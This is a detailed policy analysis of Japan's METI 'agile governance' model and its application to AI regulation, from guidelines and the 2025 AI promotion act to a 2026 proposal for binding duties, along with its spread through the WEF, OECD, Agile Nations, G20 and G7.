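Japan's regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new business on a limited scale without meeting every existing rule. As METI's April 2021 slides describe it, companies run a trial and officials use the results to revise the law. This should make the sandbox one of the most useful parts of the model for technology that nobody yet understands well.

Few companies have used the regulatory sandbox. By the end of March 2026 the government had approved 21 projects involving 23 companies in which METI was a responsible ministry, and none in the previous twelve months, according to METI's *規制のサンドボックス制度、グレーゾーン解消制度及び新事業特例制度の活用結果* (2026). Officials had given 302 answers under a related procedure that lets a company ask whether its plan is legal, including 15 in the same twelve months. Many companies may need only a clear answer about existing law, which is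 much cheaper than a trial.

METI's totals do not show how many trials led to a change in the law, so they cannot be used to calculate the sandbox's success rate. The law did change for electric scooters, for example. Companies tested them on university campuses under the sandbox from 2019 and later on public roads under a separate exemption. In 2022 the Diet amended the Road Traffic Act to create a category for them. But with only 21 projects, the sandbox could have supplied the evidence for only a small part of Japan's regulatory reform.

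METI also paid a consultancy, Mizuho Research & Technologies, to study agile governance in practice. The first survey, finished in March 2022, was to cover about eight cases. The second, a year later, covered six, including the investigation of telecommunications accidents, the US system for certifying medical software and private enforcement of Japan's data protection law. Two of the six concerned the transparency act. One of these examined specific proposals for making the act more effective, so METI was already considering its weaknesses less than two years after it took effect. METI kept the second survey's findings confidential, so companies and researchers could not learn from them.

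## How Japan applied the model to AI

For AI, Japan kept METI's guidelines and its regular reviews, but until late 2026 it left out the binding goal that the guidelines were meant to serve. Makers of gas appliances must meet essential safety requirements but can choose how. AI developers had no such requirement specific to AI, so they had no legal target against which to explain their practices.

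| Part of METI's model | Japan's rules for AI in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| **Binding goals** | None specific to AI, though privacy, copyright and other existing laws applied |
| **Guidelines** | Detailed guidelines for business, plus shorter guidance under a 2025 act |
| **Disclosure** | Voluntary, apart from a duty to cooperate with the government that carried no penalty |
| **Review cycles** | New versions of the guidelines and the national AI plan about once a year |
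| **Liability** | Ordinary negligence and product liability law |

In November 2026 the government proposed binding duties for providers of the most capable AI.

### METI's case against a general AI law

METI worked on AI and agile governance at the same time. Hiroki Habuka and Hirofumi Sugano, both from its Information Economy Division, presented the two projects in a single session of JDLA's study group in February 2021. That July, a separate METI expert group on AI principles published its recommendations in *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021). Two of the expert group's 19 members led consumer organisations, which were not represented on the Study Group behind agile governance.

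The expert group thought Japan already had its goals for AI in the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which a government council had adopted in 2019. These principles cover matters such as privacy, fairness and transparency. But when members of an industry group tried to turn such principles into company rules, they found them too general and asked for practical guidelines. METI recommended non-binding guidelines because it feared that binding ones would hinder innovation.

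When Japan applied the model to AI, it replaced the statute with a statement of principles. This was an important change, because a company cannot break the law by missing a principle, as it can by missing a statutory goal under METI's 2020 design.

The report concluded that binding requirements for AI in general were "deemed unnecessary at the moment", citing industry opinion and a government handbook meant to teach consumers about AI. Neither ground is strong. METI had read companies' comments on the European Commission's plans for an AI law, and many of these companies accepted binding rules for high-risk uses in principle if the Commission defined those uses narrowly. Rules on identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features drew generally favourable comments. Industry's opposition to a law covering all AI therefore did not extend to every AI law. The report also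 conceded that educating consumers would not be enough, because they depend on companies for suitable information.

Elsewhere in the report, METI made two better arguments. First, the same technology can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. For example, people can easily refuse to use face recognition to unlock a phone, but they cannot easily refuse to be tracked by cameras across a city centre. A law covering all face recognition would treat both uses alike. Second, cars and medical devices already had their own regulators and safety rules, and METI wanted those regulators to deal with AI in their fields.

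These arguments suit AI with a known use. A regulator of medical devices can judge a program that reads X-rays, but no single regulator is responsible for a model that can write software, give medical advice and help plan a cyberattack. METI was not considering such models, as a footnote in the report limits "AI" to "Weak AI", mainly machine learning of the kind already in practical use.

The expert group also left several problems unresolved. It admitted that companies might lack a reason to follow non-binding guidelines, and suggested publicity or extra points in government procurement as incentives. It thought officials should monitor uptake only loosely, perhaps with a survey. It repeated the Study Group's warning that negligence law might leave victims without compensation, and called for more discussion of liability.

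### The guidelines and their revisions

METI released its *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.0* (2021) on the same day as the report. The guidelines applied the agile cycle, which METI had designed for many parties, to how a company manages its own AI. Later versions came at uneven intervals.

| Version | Date | Time since previous version |
|---|---|---|
| METI's governance guidelines 1.0 | 9 July 2021 | – |
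| METI's governance guidelines 1.1 | 28 January 2022 | 7 months |
| AI Guidelines for Business 1.0 | 19 April 2024 | 27 months |
| AI Guidelines for Business 1.1 | March 2025 | 11 months |
| AI Guidelines for Business 1.2 | 31 March 2026 | 12 months |

ChatGPT was released during the longest gap, in November 2022. In May 2023, a government council listed the issues that generative AI raised, and the new guidelines came out eleven months later. These merged METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1* (2022) with two older sets of guidelines from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), according to the ministries' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024). Companies therefore had one official document to consult instead of three.

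The AI Guidelines for Business, which are not legally binding, give separate advice to developers who build AI models, providers who put them into products, and businesses that use them. The main text explains what each group should aim for, and a much longer annex explains how to achieve it, with checklists and worksheets. The guidelines also include the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced systems.

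During a month of public consultation on the guidelines in early 2024, the ministries received 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals, according to their published summary. Respondents included Google, Microsoft Japan and the business federation Keidanren, as well as a federation of animation workers, several publishers' associations and a group that campaigns against discrimination. MIC's committee on the guidelines had 32 members in March 2026. Eleven worked for companies, including Google, Amazon Web Services and SoftBank. One represented Shufuren, a national consumer federation, and she attended the meetings in February and March 2026 that settled the latest text. Consumers were still heavily outnumbered, but the mix of participants was closer to what METI's model calls for than the Study Group's had been.

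Version 1.2 was still current in late 2026. Its main addition concerns AI agents, which it defines as systems that sense their environment and act autonomously to reach particular goals. MIC and METI's March 2026 slides on the revision list new risks from these agents, such as unintended actions, new routes for attackers and internal data sent outside the company. The ministries advise companies to give agents as few permissions as possible and to have a person decide at certain points. They also warn developers that the reasons a language model gives for an answer are a plausible explanation, not a description of how it reached the answer, which matters because agile governance relies on explanation.

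The revision also clarified some of the roles of developers and providers. Developers are responsible for training a model further so that it behaves as people intend, while providers add safeguards around the model in their products. A small firm that fine-tunes another company's model and sells the result now counts as both a developer and a provider.

The work took about five and a half months, from asking committee members for their views in October 2025 to publication. MIC's March 2026 paper on the year's work shows that the ministries chose to make all the changes together at the end of the financial year. They also put off a full treatment of "agentic AI", a term for more complex systems of agents, until a later year and planned only a footnote. But in a survey the previous autumn, a third of respondents said they already developed, supplied or used advanced AI, a category that included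 agents and generative AI that handles images or sound as well as text. Although an annual revision is fast for a government document, it is slow for agents, and a company that followed only the official text would have had little specific advice on them until March 2026.

### How many companies use the guidelines

MIC has surveyed companies about the guidelines twice. Its *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024) describes the first survey, which MIC sent out through three industry bodies in October 2024. MIC hoped for about 50 responses and received 80, and 79 per cent of respondents were aware of the guidelines.

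The second survey ran from 15 October to 7 November 2025 through five industry bodies. It drew 120 responses from 112 companies, according to MIC's February 2026 summary. Eighty-one per cent of respondents were aware of the guidelines. Thirty-five per cent said their company shared or used them company-wide, and 46 per cent said their own department had used them in its work on AI governance, up from the year before. Some had used them, for example, to write a company policy or review contracts.

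These figures almost certainly overstate how well Japanese companies in general know the guidelines. MIC chose bodies with many members that work with AI, and in 2025 it added the AI Governance Association, whose members have an interest in the subject. That addition alone could explain the rise from 79 to 81 per cent. The sample included only ten developers, far too few to show how companies that build AI models behave. The survey also did not check whether companies that consulted the guidelines followed them.

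The survey asked respondents to choose up to five aspects of AI governance that they considered especially important. Security was chosen 67 times, false information 59 times and privacy 48 times. Only six respondents chose explaining how they were following the guidelines. Companies may still explain themselves without ranking it in their top five, but they clearly did not share METI's view, reflected in "comply and explain", that explanation is central.

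Companies and committee members complained that the guidelines were long, abstract and hard to search. One wrote that the text worked like a dictionary, when companies wanted to know what steps to take. Another pointed out that the guidelines depend on companies' goodwill because nobody can enforce them, and asked for a benefit for companies that comply. The ministries responded with a beginner's guide and a chatbot, and considered an award for good practice. These measures may help companies that want to comply but find the text difficult, though they give unwilling companies little reason to change.

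### What the 2025 act requires

In the first half of 2024, the government was considering firmer regulation. By February 2025 it had moved away from this, according to CSIS (2025), a US think tank. An expert group's interim report that month proposed a law to support official guidelines and investigations. It found that existing laws already covered many of the important risks, including those to privacy and copyright. Governments abroad were also taking different approaches. The European Union had passed a detailed AI law with fines, while the new US administration had just revoked its predecessor's main order on AI.

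The Diet passed the AI promotion act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. In their August 2026 guide to the text, One Asia Lawyers explain that only one of its 28 articles, Article 7, sets out duties for companies in any real sense. It has two parts:

- Companies must *endeavour* to use AI actively, to make their business more efficient and create new industries.
- They must *cooperate* with measures taken by the national and local governments.

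Article 7 covers developers, providers and any business that uses AI in its work. A minister told the Diet that it also covers foreign companies doing business with people in Japan. The act's most specific instruction to companies is to use more AI. It also has general principles about transparency and the risk of crime, leaks and copyright infringement, but it sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

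Article 16 requires the state to study how people are developing and using AI, analyse cases where improper use has violated people's rights, and respond with guidance, advice, information or other measures. A company that refuses to answer questions breaches its duty to cooperate but faces no fine. Officials may be able to publish its name, and press reports said the government was considering this for some cases. Being named could hurt a consumer brand but would matter less to a company that few customers have heard of.

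The act adopted METI's idea of the state as facilitator but not the binding minimum that METI had wanted legislatures to set. It did give the government a firmer basis for asking questions than voluntary guidelines had. A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the act is working and make any changes it finds necessary.

Committees in both houses of the Diet attached resolutions asking officials to protect trade secrets and avoid heavy demands for disclosure. But the committees also asked the government to consider binding measures, in proportion to the risk, if new dangers appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

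### Plans, guidance and the AI Safety Institute

The act required the government to write guidance for companies and a national AI plan, and both appeared in December 2025. The guidance sets no absolute standard but lists ten considerations, from safety to fair competition. It recommends that companies involve senior managers in AI governance, prepare for breakdowns and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. One of its four basic policies is an "agile" response, described as running a plan-do-check-act cycle flexibly and quickly. This is narrower than METI's model, which added an outer cycle to review the goals.

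The government itself runs something closer to that outer cycle. The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, aiming to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Agile response was one of the plan's three principles, and the government decided to revise the plan every year for the time being. Officials published the first revised draft sooner than that, in June 2026, because AI had advanced so quickly. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), they were responding to the growing danger of cyberattacks using models such as Claude Mythos, from the US company Anthropic. The draft called for closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers.

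The cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July 2026. Most of it is about growth, and the first two policies in the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) are to adopt AI and to create it. But the plan also committed the government to "responsible agile governance", which meant using Article 16 more readily and continually reviewing the legal framework, including the act itself. According to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had used the same phrase in May, when it called for stronger oversight alongside innovation. A chapter heading in the party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), which moves from "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust", still echoes METI's older argument.

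Officials need people who can test advanced models to review the rules for them. Japan set up its AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI. Longterm Wiki's *Launch of Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI)* describes its task as studying how to evaluate AI safety, in cooperation with similar institutes in the United States and Britain. The institute has published guides to evaluation and to *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the AI Guidelines for Business refer companies to both. In the first Basic Plan, the government promised the institute more staff, according to Particle News' *Japan approves first AI Basic Plan to deliver trustworthy AI*.

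The institute provides some of the standards that AI auditors lacked. But apart from the general duty to cooperate, the act did not require developers to give the institute their models before release. The institute could therefore test a model for dangerous abilities only if the developer agreed or had already made the model available.

### Disclosure of training data

Copyright was the first clear test of voluntary disclosure for generative AI. Writers, artists and publishers want to know whether developers trained models on their work, and only the developers have that information. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office proposed a code for companies to voluntarily disclose how they collect training data and, under certain conditions, answer requests for more detail, as Japan Today reported in *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*.

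The code uses "comply or explain", the older approach that METI had wanted to replace with "comply *and* explain". A developer can decline to disclose its data sources if it gives a reason. In corporate governance, METI worried that companies would comply only in form, but here it seems more likely that developers won't comply. A developer that fears a copyright claim has good reason to withhold its sources, and can cite trade secrets as its explanation.

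*Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reports that by the time the government adopted the code around the start of September 2026, many members of the public doubted it would work because it was not binding. Their doubt is reasonable, but online reactions are a poor measure of national opinion, and it was too early to know how developers would respond. The code could still help if large customers refuse to buy from developers that disclose nothing.

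### The proposal for binding duties

The government began to move away from purely voluntary rules in November 2026. On 11 November a Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft of changes to the 2025 act, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Under the draft, companies with AI above a certain capability level would have to take safety measures and report to the government. If the measures were inadequate, officials could recommend improvements and then order them, with penalties for disobeying an order.

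A week later the group narrowed the scope to providers of high-performance AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The scope would include foreign companies, and only companies that failed to report or defied an order would face penalties, according to 日本時事新聞. The government outlined a bill on 27 November, according to Nippon.com's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), published the same day. Sina's account of a Kyodo report adds that companies would have to report serious incidents and that the bill was also meant to address AI that escapes human control.

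*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the proposed penalties are fines of up to 100 million yen and up to a year in prison for individuals, and that officials could inspect companies on site. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among the companies covered.

The proposal would restore the part of METI's model that Japan had left out. The law would require companies to achieve safety and to account for how they do it. The proposal is milder than METI's 2020 design in one respect, because a developer with poor safeguards would face a penalty only after ignoring an order. This avoids the objection that METI's criminal-law ideas might leave a blameless company dependent on a prosecutor's leniency after an accident. But officials would have to notice poor safeguards before anyone exploits them.

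The proposed maximum fine of 100 million yen looks small. It is a tenth of the maximum for a company that bribes foreign officials, and a twentieth of the surcharge that a company with 10 billion yen in relevant sales could face under the smartphone competition law. A large developer could easily afford it, so deterrence would depend mostly on the threat of prison, inspections and damage to the developer's reputation. Those threats are weaker against a developer with no staff or offices in Japan.

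Supporters of agile governance could fairly point out that Japan went from an act without penalties to an outline of binding duties in 18 months, compared with almost five years for app stores. But the government learned of the danger mainly from the abilities of a foreign company's model. The annual survey was unlikely to reveal it, because it covered only ten developers and focused on how companies used the guidelines and managed risks, not on what their models could do. If the Diet passes the bill's reporting duties, officials would have a more direct source of information.

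## The World Economic Forum, Agile Nations and the OECD as channels

While Japanese ministries applied agile governance at home, METI promoted it abroad, where the name and several of the ideas were already in use. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, defined "agile governance" almost three years before METI used the term for its model. Ideas and officials then moved back and forth between METI, the Forum and the OECD, so a foreign document that recommends agile regulation is not necessarily based on Japan's model.

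### Agile governance before METI

In May 2013, the American legal scholar Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a "governance coordination committee" for emerging technologies. Their slides, *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2013), describe a "nimble" body that would look for gaps in oversight and avoid regulation where possible. They developed the proposal two years later in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

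In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, Wallach and Marchant (2018) compare such a committee to an orchestra's conductor, who coordinates the players without playing for them. A committee on AI would collect existing standards and programmes in one place, warn of problems nobody was handling, and bring companies, officials and others together to negotiate solutions.

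Like METI, they argued that legislation is too slow for new technology. They preferred soft law because more people can take part in writing it and can revise it faster. They admitted that its weakness is enforcement, and suggested several indirect methods:

- In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own public commitments, because the broken promise misled consumers.
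- A court can use an industry standard to judge whether a company took enough care.
- An insurer can require a company to follow a safety code before covering it.
- Governments and large companies can refuse to buy products that do not meet a standard.

According to the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, an analysis of soft-law programmes found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Programmes were more effective when they had credible indirect enforcement and when people saw them as legitimate. In the later *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen describe soft law as a lever to use while governments are too slow to create binding international rules for AI.

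The World Economic Forum launched a global initiative on agile governance in January 2018 and published a white paper, *Agile Governance* (World Economic Forum, 2018), that April. The paper defines the term as policymaking that is "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable" and no longer the work of governments alone. The Forum and the two scholars were in contact, since Wallach had written an article for the Forum on controlling AI.

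This definition lists qualities but no procedure for achieving them, so two governments could both claim to meet it while doing very different things. In its April 2021 slides, METI similarly criticized the white paper for discussing layers of governance, design thinking and multistakeholder work without giving a concrete way to put them into practice.

### What METI added

METI's main procedural addition was the outer cycle, in which people review goals as well as methods. It seems to have come from engineering. In METI's *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第14回 議事録* (2021), the minutes of a September meeting, a Study Group member traces the two loops to Japan's DEOS (Dependability Engineering for Open Systems) Association, which works on keeping systems reliable as their surroundings change.

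The discussion also produced a suggestion for starting outer reviews. Designers often know in advance what kind of change would force them to redesign a system. If they recorded the conditions their design depends on, using a tool such as the association's D-Case, people could notice sooner when one of them changed. For example, a bank could record that its lending software is acceptable only while rejected applicants can go to lenders that use different software. If a fifth competitor then bought the same software, that would be a reason to call a review.

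METI's "governance of governance" is less original. Marchant and Wallach used almost the same phrase in their 2013 title, and both proposals try to match each problem with a suitable tool. The proposals differ mainly in how they divide the work. Marchant and Wallach wanted a committee for each technology, whereas METI divides tasks by function, such as payments or identity checks, and has the law set the level of the goals.

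Liability reform is the most distinctive part of METI's model. Wallach and Marchant also wanted courts and insurers to put pressure on companies, and suggested that governments punish those who cause harm by violating soft-law standards. But they expected courts to mostly apply existing law, while METI proposed changing the law to include strict liability, a compensation fund and deferred prosecution.

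### The Forum's Japan centre

In July 2018, the Forum opened a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Japan with METI and the Asia Pacific Initiative, a Tokyo think tank. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the Forum's name for simultaneous advances in digital, biological and physical technology. The centre's first head was Chizuru Suga, a METI official who had helped oversee financial technology.

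In the World Economic Forum's *Five Years of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan* (2023), Suga describes the centre's origins. Before it existed, she and other officials had worked with a group of lawyers and found similar regulatory problems in many sectors, from transport to healthcare. They proposed replacing Japan's separate laws for each industry with a more flexible approach. People praised the proposal, but little changed. Suga compares the centre to a "skunk works", a unit that works outside a company's normal hierarchy to develop new ideas.

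METI officials had therefore formed much of their diagnosis before they adopted the Forum's vocabulary. The Forum gave them an international audience and a place outside the ministry to develop that diagnosis.

The people in charge also overlapped. Suga sat as an observer on METI's Study Group in 2020 and led the centre until June 2021. The next month she became director of the METI division that ran the Study Group. Her successor at the centre, Yoshitaka Yamamuro, had worked at METI for 15 years and also attended the Study Group as an observer. The overlap helped the two organisations work together, but the Forum's support for METI's ideas was therefore not independent.

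The centre's agile governance project held a series of seminars on digital government and, with Hitachi and volunteers from METI, published a white paper on trust. In April 2021, Japan hosted the Forum's online Global Technology Governance Summit, which brought together more than 40 governments and international organisations, as well as 150 companies. The project also helped start the Agile 50, a list of influential people in government reform. Habuka, METI's lead author, was on the 2020 list.

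The same project also brought some ideas into Japan. The centre's staff studied how Denmark checks that new laws are suitable for digital administration, and recommended a similar process to a Japanese minister. The Digital Agency's check of new bills for "analogue" rules resembles the Danish process. Yamamuro also recalls urging the digital minister in August 2021 to put the centre's ideas into practice, and credits the centre with helping to start the government's review of old rules. These are participants' recollections in an anniversary publication, so they may overstate the centre's influence. The centre's later work included a summit and a task force for the G7 in April 2023.

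### The Forum's toolkit for regulators

In December 2020, two months before METI released its draft on agile governance, the Forum published a practical guide for regulators. The World Economic Forum's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020) came out of a project with the British government. It sets out seven techniques:

- looking ahead for new technologies
- regulating outcomes
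- allowing experiments
- using data to monitor and enforce rules
- relying partly on industry's own rules
- coordinating regulators within a country
- cooperating with regulators abroad

Habuka and the former METI official Keita Nishiyama contributed to the guide, as did two OECD officials. Japan's financial regulator, its transport ministry and METI helped test the framework. The guide names Japan, Finland and Britain as governments that had recently developed strategies for more agile regulation.

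Most of the seven techniques also appear in METI's model, but none involves reforming liability law. The Forum said there was often "too little evidence of the impact" to recommend the techniques definitively. It also advised regulators to adjust as conditions changed, because predictable rules may matter more than flexible ones once innovation slows.

### Agile Nations

On 25 November 2020, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Denmark, Italy and the United Arab Emirates signed the Agile Nations Charter. Ministers announced it the following month at an event organised by the World Economic Forum and the OECD, according to the Forum's *Nations Sign First Agreement to Unlock Potential of Emerging Tech* (2020). METI signed for Japan, and the Forum and the OECD became observers. The United Kingdom championed the network and was its first chair.

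In the charter, Agile Nations members agree to favour outcomes over process, consult widely, let companies test new products and intervene when rules are not achieving their aims. They also agree to help companies introduce products across the seven countries. The charter defines "rules" to include "digital architecture" as well as regulations and standards, which may reflect METI's interest in regulating through the design of systems. But it does not mention liability reform or a regular review of the goals behind the rules.

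The charter is voluntary and not legally binding. Members accept that other policies will sometimes take precedence, and they can opt out of projects as long as they take part in at least one.

In October 2021, ministers approved ten projects. The UK government's progress report *Agile Nations* (March 2022) lists roles that show how much each country took part.

| Country | Projects led | Projects supported | Projects observed |
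|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| **Canada** | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| **United Arab Emirates** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Singapore** | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Denmark** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Italy** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Japan** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Japan did the minimum expected under the charter. Its only project was a guidebook to agile governance, with the United Arab Emirates as the only partner. METI planned to use the draft of its third report for the guidebook and ask the other members for comments. Japan therefore used the network mainly to explain its model. It had no formal role in the projects on sandboxes and anticipating new technology, where it could have compared its methods with those of other countries.

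By March 2022, the network had produced mostly preparatory work. Denmark had surveyed members on their use of sandboxes and similar tools. A group led by Canada had met seven times to discuss security checks on air cargo and had persuaded industry representatives that a common approach was worth pursuing. Britain, Canada and Singapore were drafting a joint statement on the security of internet-connected products. The British government reported no rule changes by members as a result of the network, but the projects had started only about five months earlier.

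There is little evidence of what the network did next. The United Arab Emirates took over as chair in April 2022 and planned a platform for sharing knowledge, as well as work on regulating the metaverse. The charter's initial two-year term ended that November. The UK government's *Agile Nations* page still lists the United Arab Emirates as chair "until April 2023", and the Government of Canada's *Agile Nations* (2025), updated that October, lists only the 2021 work programme. Officials may have kept cooperating without updating these pages. But members had agreed to publish a work programme after each annual meeting, so the network has probably become inactive or much less active.

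### The OECD recommendation

The OECD adopted its *Recommendation for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* in October 2021. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, though members are expected to try to follow them. METI's third report summarised this one as covering outcome-based regulation, the use of data to assess risks and enforce rules, and international cooperation.

Delegates from the OECD's Regulatory Policy Committee and its Network of Economic Regulators formed a joint steering group to oversee the drafting, and the group also consulted specialists in digital policy and finance (OECD, 2024). The committee had discussed a concept note, "Effective rulemaking in the Fourth Industrial Revolution", in November 2019 and called for principles on agile regulation.

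This was two months before METI presented an early version of its first report at an OECD conference, so the project cannot have originated in METI's reports. The note's title also uses the Forum's phrase rather than METI's "Society 5.0".

METI may still have influenced the result. It reported in its April 2021 slides that more than 200 experts attended the January 2020 conference and that OECD and Forum documents often cited the first report. It also reported that Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, called the report the most comprehensive and sophisticated so far on governing a digital society. But Wyckoff was praising METI's analysis, and delegates from the regulatory committees were responsible for the recommendation.

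METI itself described these developments as parallel, writing in its third report that international discussion of agile governance had started to grow "around the same time" as it released its own reports. The recommendation shows that OECD governments could agree on the general approach, but not what effect it had. An implementation review could help establish that by checking what members changed afterwards and whether they would have done so anyway.

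METI's third report also mentions international standards as a way to spread its ideas. Work on an agreement at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began in July 2020 and grew to include nearly 100 experts from 27 countries. But the agreement's themes were the broader ideas of Society 5.0, such as human-centredness and cyber-physical systems.

### Interest and adoption abroad

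METI's best-known evidence of foreign interest is a visitor count. In September 2021, Habuka told the Study Group that the English draft of the second report had attracted about 11,000 visits from around the world within two weeks. The number may refer to views of a LinkedIn post, since the April slides break down visits to such a post by country. In either case, many people saw something about the model, but the count does not measure how many read the report or used it in their work.

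The slides also quote praise from abroad. The deputy head of the Danish Business Authority wrote that good ideas sometimes come from "the other side of the world" and liked how the report combined agile governance with digital issues. The chair of Sweden's committee on technological innovation and ethics called the report great input for the committee's work.

These officials knew the subject, so their praise means more than a visitor count. But METI chose the quotations, and none of the people quoted said they would change a rule. Some were already involved in agile governance. The Danish Business Authority had signed the Agile Nations Charter, and its deputy head had contributed to the Forum's toolkit along with Habuka. Another compliment came from someone who used to work on agile governance at the Forum.

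A foreign law or official guideline would be better evidence of adoption if it cited METI's reports or included a distinctive part of the model, such as the outer cycle or the liability reforms. Using the phrase "agile governance" is not enough. At the September 2021 meeting, one Study Group member worried about "agile governance wash", where organisations advertise the approach without practising it, and wanted criteria for judging what counts as agile governance.

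The closest case is METI's claim, in slides from April 2021, that Britain had written a document using the first report's framework to analyse its own regulations. METI did not name the document, and such an analysis would not show that Britain changed any rules.

The website of Vietnam's public administration academy carries *Governance for Society 5.0*, a Governance Matters interview in which Habuka explains the two cycles and recommends reforming corporate penalties. A Vietnamese official also contributed to the Forum's toolkit. Singapore joined Agile Nations but did not take part in Japan's guidebook project. None of this shows that Vietnam, Singapore or any other member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has based a rule on METI's reports.

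Some Study Group members wanted METI to be more deliberate about promoting the model. One asked how Japan would benefit from other countries using it. Another thought Japan had at most three years to outline a new legal system, because the European Union was preparing laws on AI and liability. This member thought a coherent system would let Japan respond to European concerns about AI while justifying a different approach.

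The Forum's version of agile governance has a clearer history abroad. In *Changing Mindsets to Realize the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development*, a United Nations report, Mergenthaler, Landale and Guthrie use the Forum's 2018 definition, which is unsurprising because all three worked at the Forum. In July 2025, the World Economic Forum (2025) described a new Global Regulatory Innovation Platform that it had launched with the cabinet office of the United Arab Emirates, and said the platform built on its own work on agile governance, including the 2018 white paper. The United Arab Emirates was Japan's only partner on the guidebook, so even there the Forum's version may have had more influence than METI's.

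## What the G20 and G7 texts say

Japan chaired the G20 in 2019 and the G7 in 2023, and each time it persuaded other governments to sign a text containing the word "agile". The G20 includes China, Russia and the United States, while the G7 is a smaller group of wealthy democracies. Neither group can make law, so their declarations matter only if governments act on them. The important details are therefore how firmly ministers committed themselves and whether they assigned anyone to follow up.

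### The G20 in 2019

G20 ministers for trade and the digital economy met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June 2019. Three Japanese ministers chaired the meeting, including Hiroshige Seko of METI. The joint statement (G20, 2019) has a section on "Governance Innovation", with a subtitle about "Agile and Flexible Policy Approaches". The ministers promised to "look to remove barriers to innovation" and noted that various countries had tried to make policy more flexible, for example through regulatory sandboxes. They wrote that governance should be "not only innovation-friendly but also innovative itself, while not losing legal certainty".

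Two of METI's three later slogans are recognisable here. Innovation-friendly policy is governance *for* innovation. The ministers also wanted to discuss how technology could become part of policy tools, which is governance *by* innovation. The section barely covers governance *of* innovation, the control of new risks, though the ministers discussed risks elsewhere, under AI and security. It also lacks the main parts of METI's model, such as goals in statute, companies' accounts of how they meet them and regular review of the goals. METI had not yet developed these, since the Study Group first met eleven weeks later.

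The ministers acknowledged the problem of legal uncertainty but did not suggest a solution. METI's model would have the same problem because of its open-ended goals and frequent revisions.

G20 leaders met in Osaka at the end of the month and went less far. In their declaration, they supported sharing good practices on regulation that is "innovative as well as agile, flexible, and adapted to the digital era" (G20, 2019). They kept the reference to sandboxes but not the one to legal certainty. A government could fulfil this by describing a sandbox it already had. In the same paragraph, the leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Those principles were also non-binding, but the ministers had set them out in an annex, which they did not do for "agile".

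In 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, G20 digital ministers repeated word for word the sentence about "flexible, holistic, and agile" approaches from Japan's presidency, according to the text in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. The sentence describes what some countries had already done, so repeating it did not commit any country to act.

The best-documented effect of the 2019 wording was in Japan, where METI cited the ministers' endorsement as its reason for setting up the Study Group. METI's minister had helped chair the meeting that gave the ministry this international backing for its domestic work.

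### Preparing for the G7

METI started planning for Japan's G7 presidency before it began. According to METI's minutes of a Study Group meeting on 28 December 2022, an official said that a proposal would have more legitimacy and substance if it came "bottom-up" from the private sector and others than if the government made it alone. The aim was to get the G7 ministers to agree to the proposal.

METI planned to invite experts from each G7 country to a task force, which would start from a draft by the World Economic Forum and Hiroki Habuka, the lead author of METI's three reports. Habuka told the meeting that the draft condensed the Study Group's discussions over the previous three years. The proposal was therefore less "bottom-up" than METI's description suggests, although the task force could still change it.

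The text changed before April. The December draft had headings on judicial review of due process, on a global rule of law, and on sanctions, liability and insurance. The final version has a principle on access to legal remedies but none specifically on judicial review. It replaces the global rule of law with international cooperation and omits insurance, on which METI's own liability proposals depend heavily.

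The phrase "due process" lasted longer, and the G7 ministers later adopted it. One Study Group member had predicted that it would appeal to countries with either continental or Anglo-American legal traditions. But according to a comment in the same discussion, combining due process with agile governance can be awkward, because due process traditionally protects people against surprise, and they cannot plan properly if rules change too often. The comment added that those who change a rule should explain the change and give notice, and that people who suffer unexpected losses may need compensation.

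### What the task force asked for

METI and the Forum's Japan centre held the Digital Transformation Summit in Shibukawa on 28 April 2023, the day before the G7's digital and tech ministers began meeting in nearby Takasaki. They planned it as an invitation-only event for about 100 people from government, business, universities and civil society, according to METI's *Digital Transformation Summit (DX Summit) to Be Held* (2023). The Forum's centre also arranged an "Agile Governance Summit" of similar size in Tokyo on 27 April.

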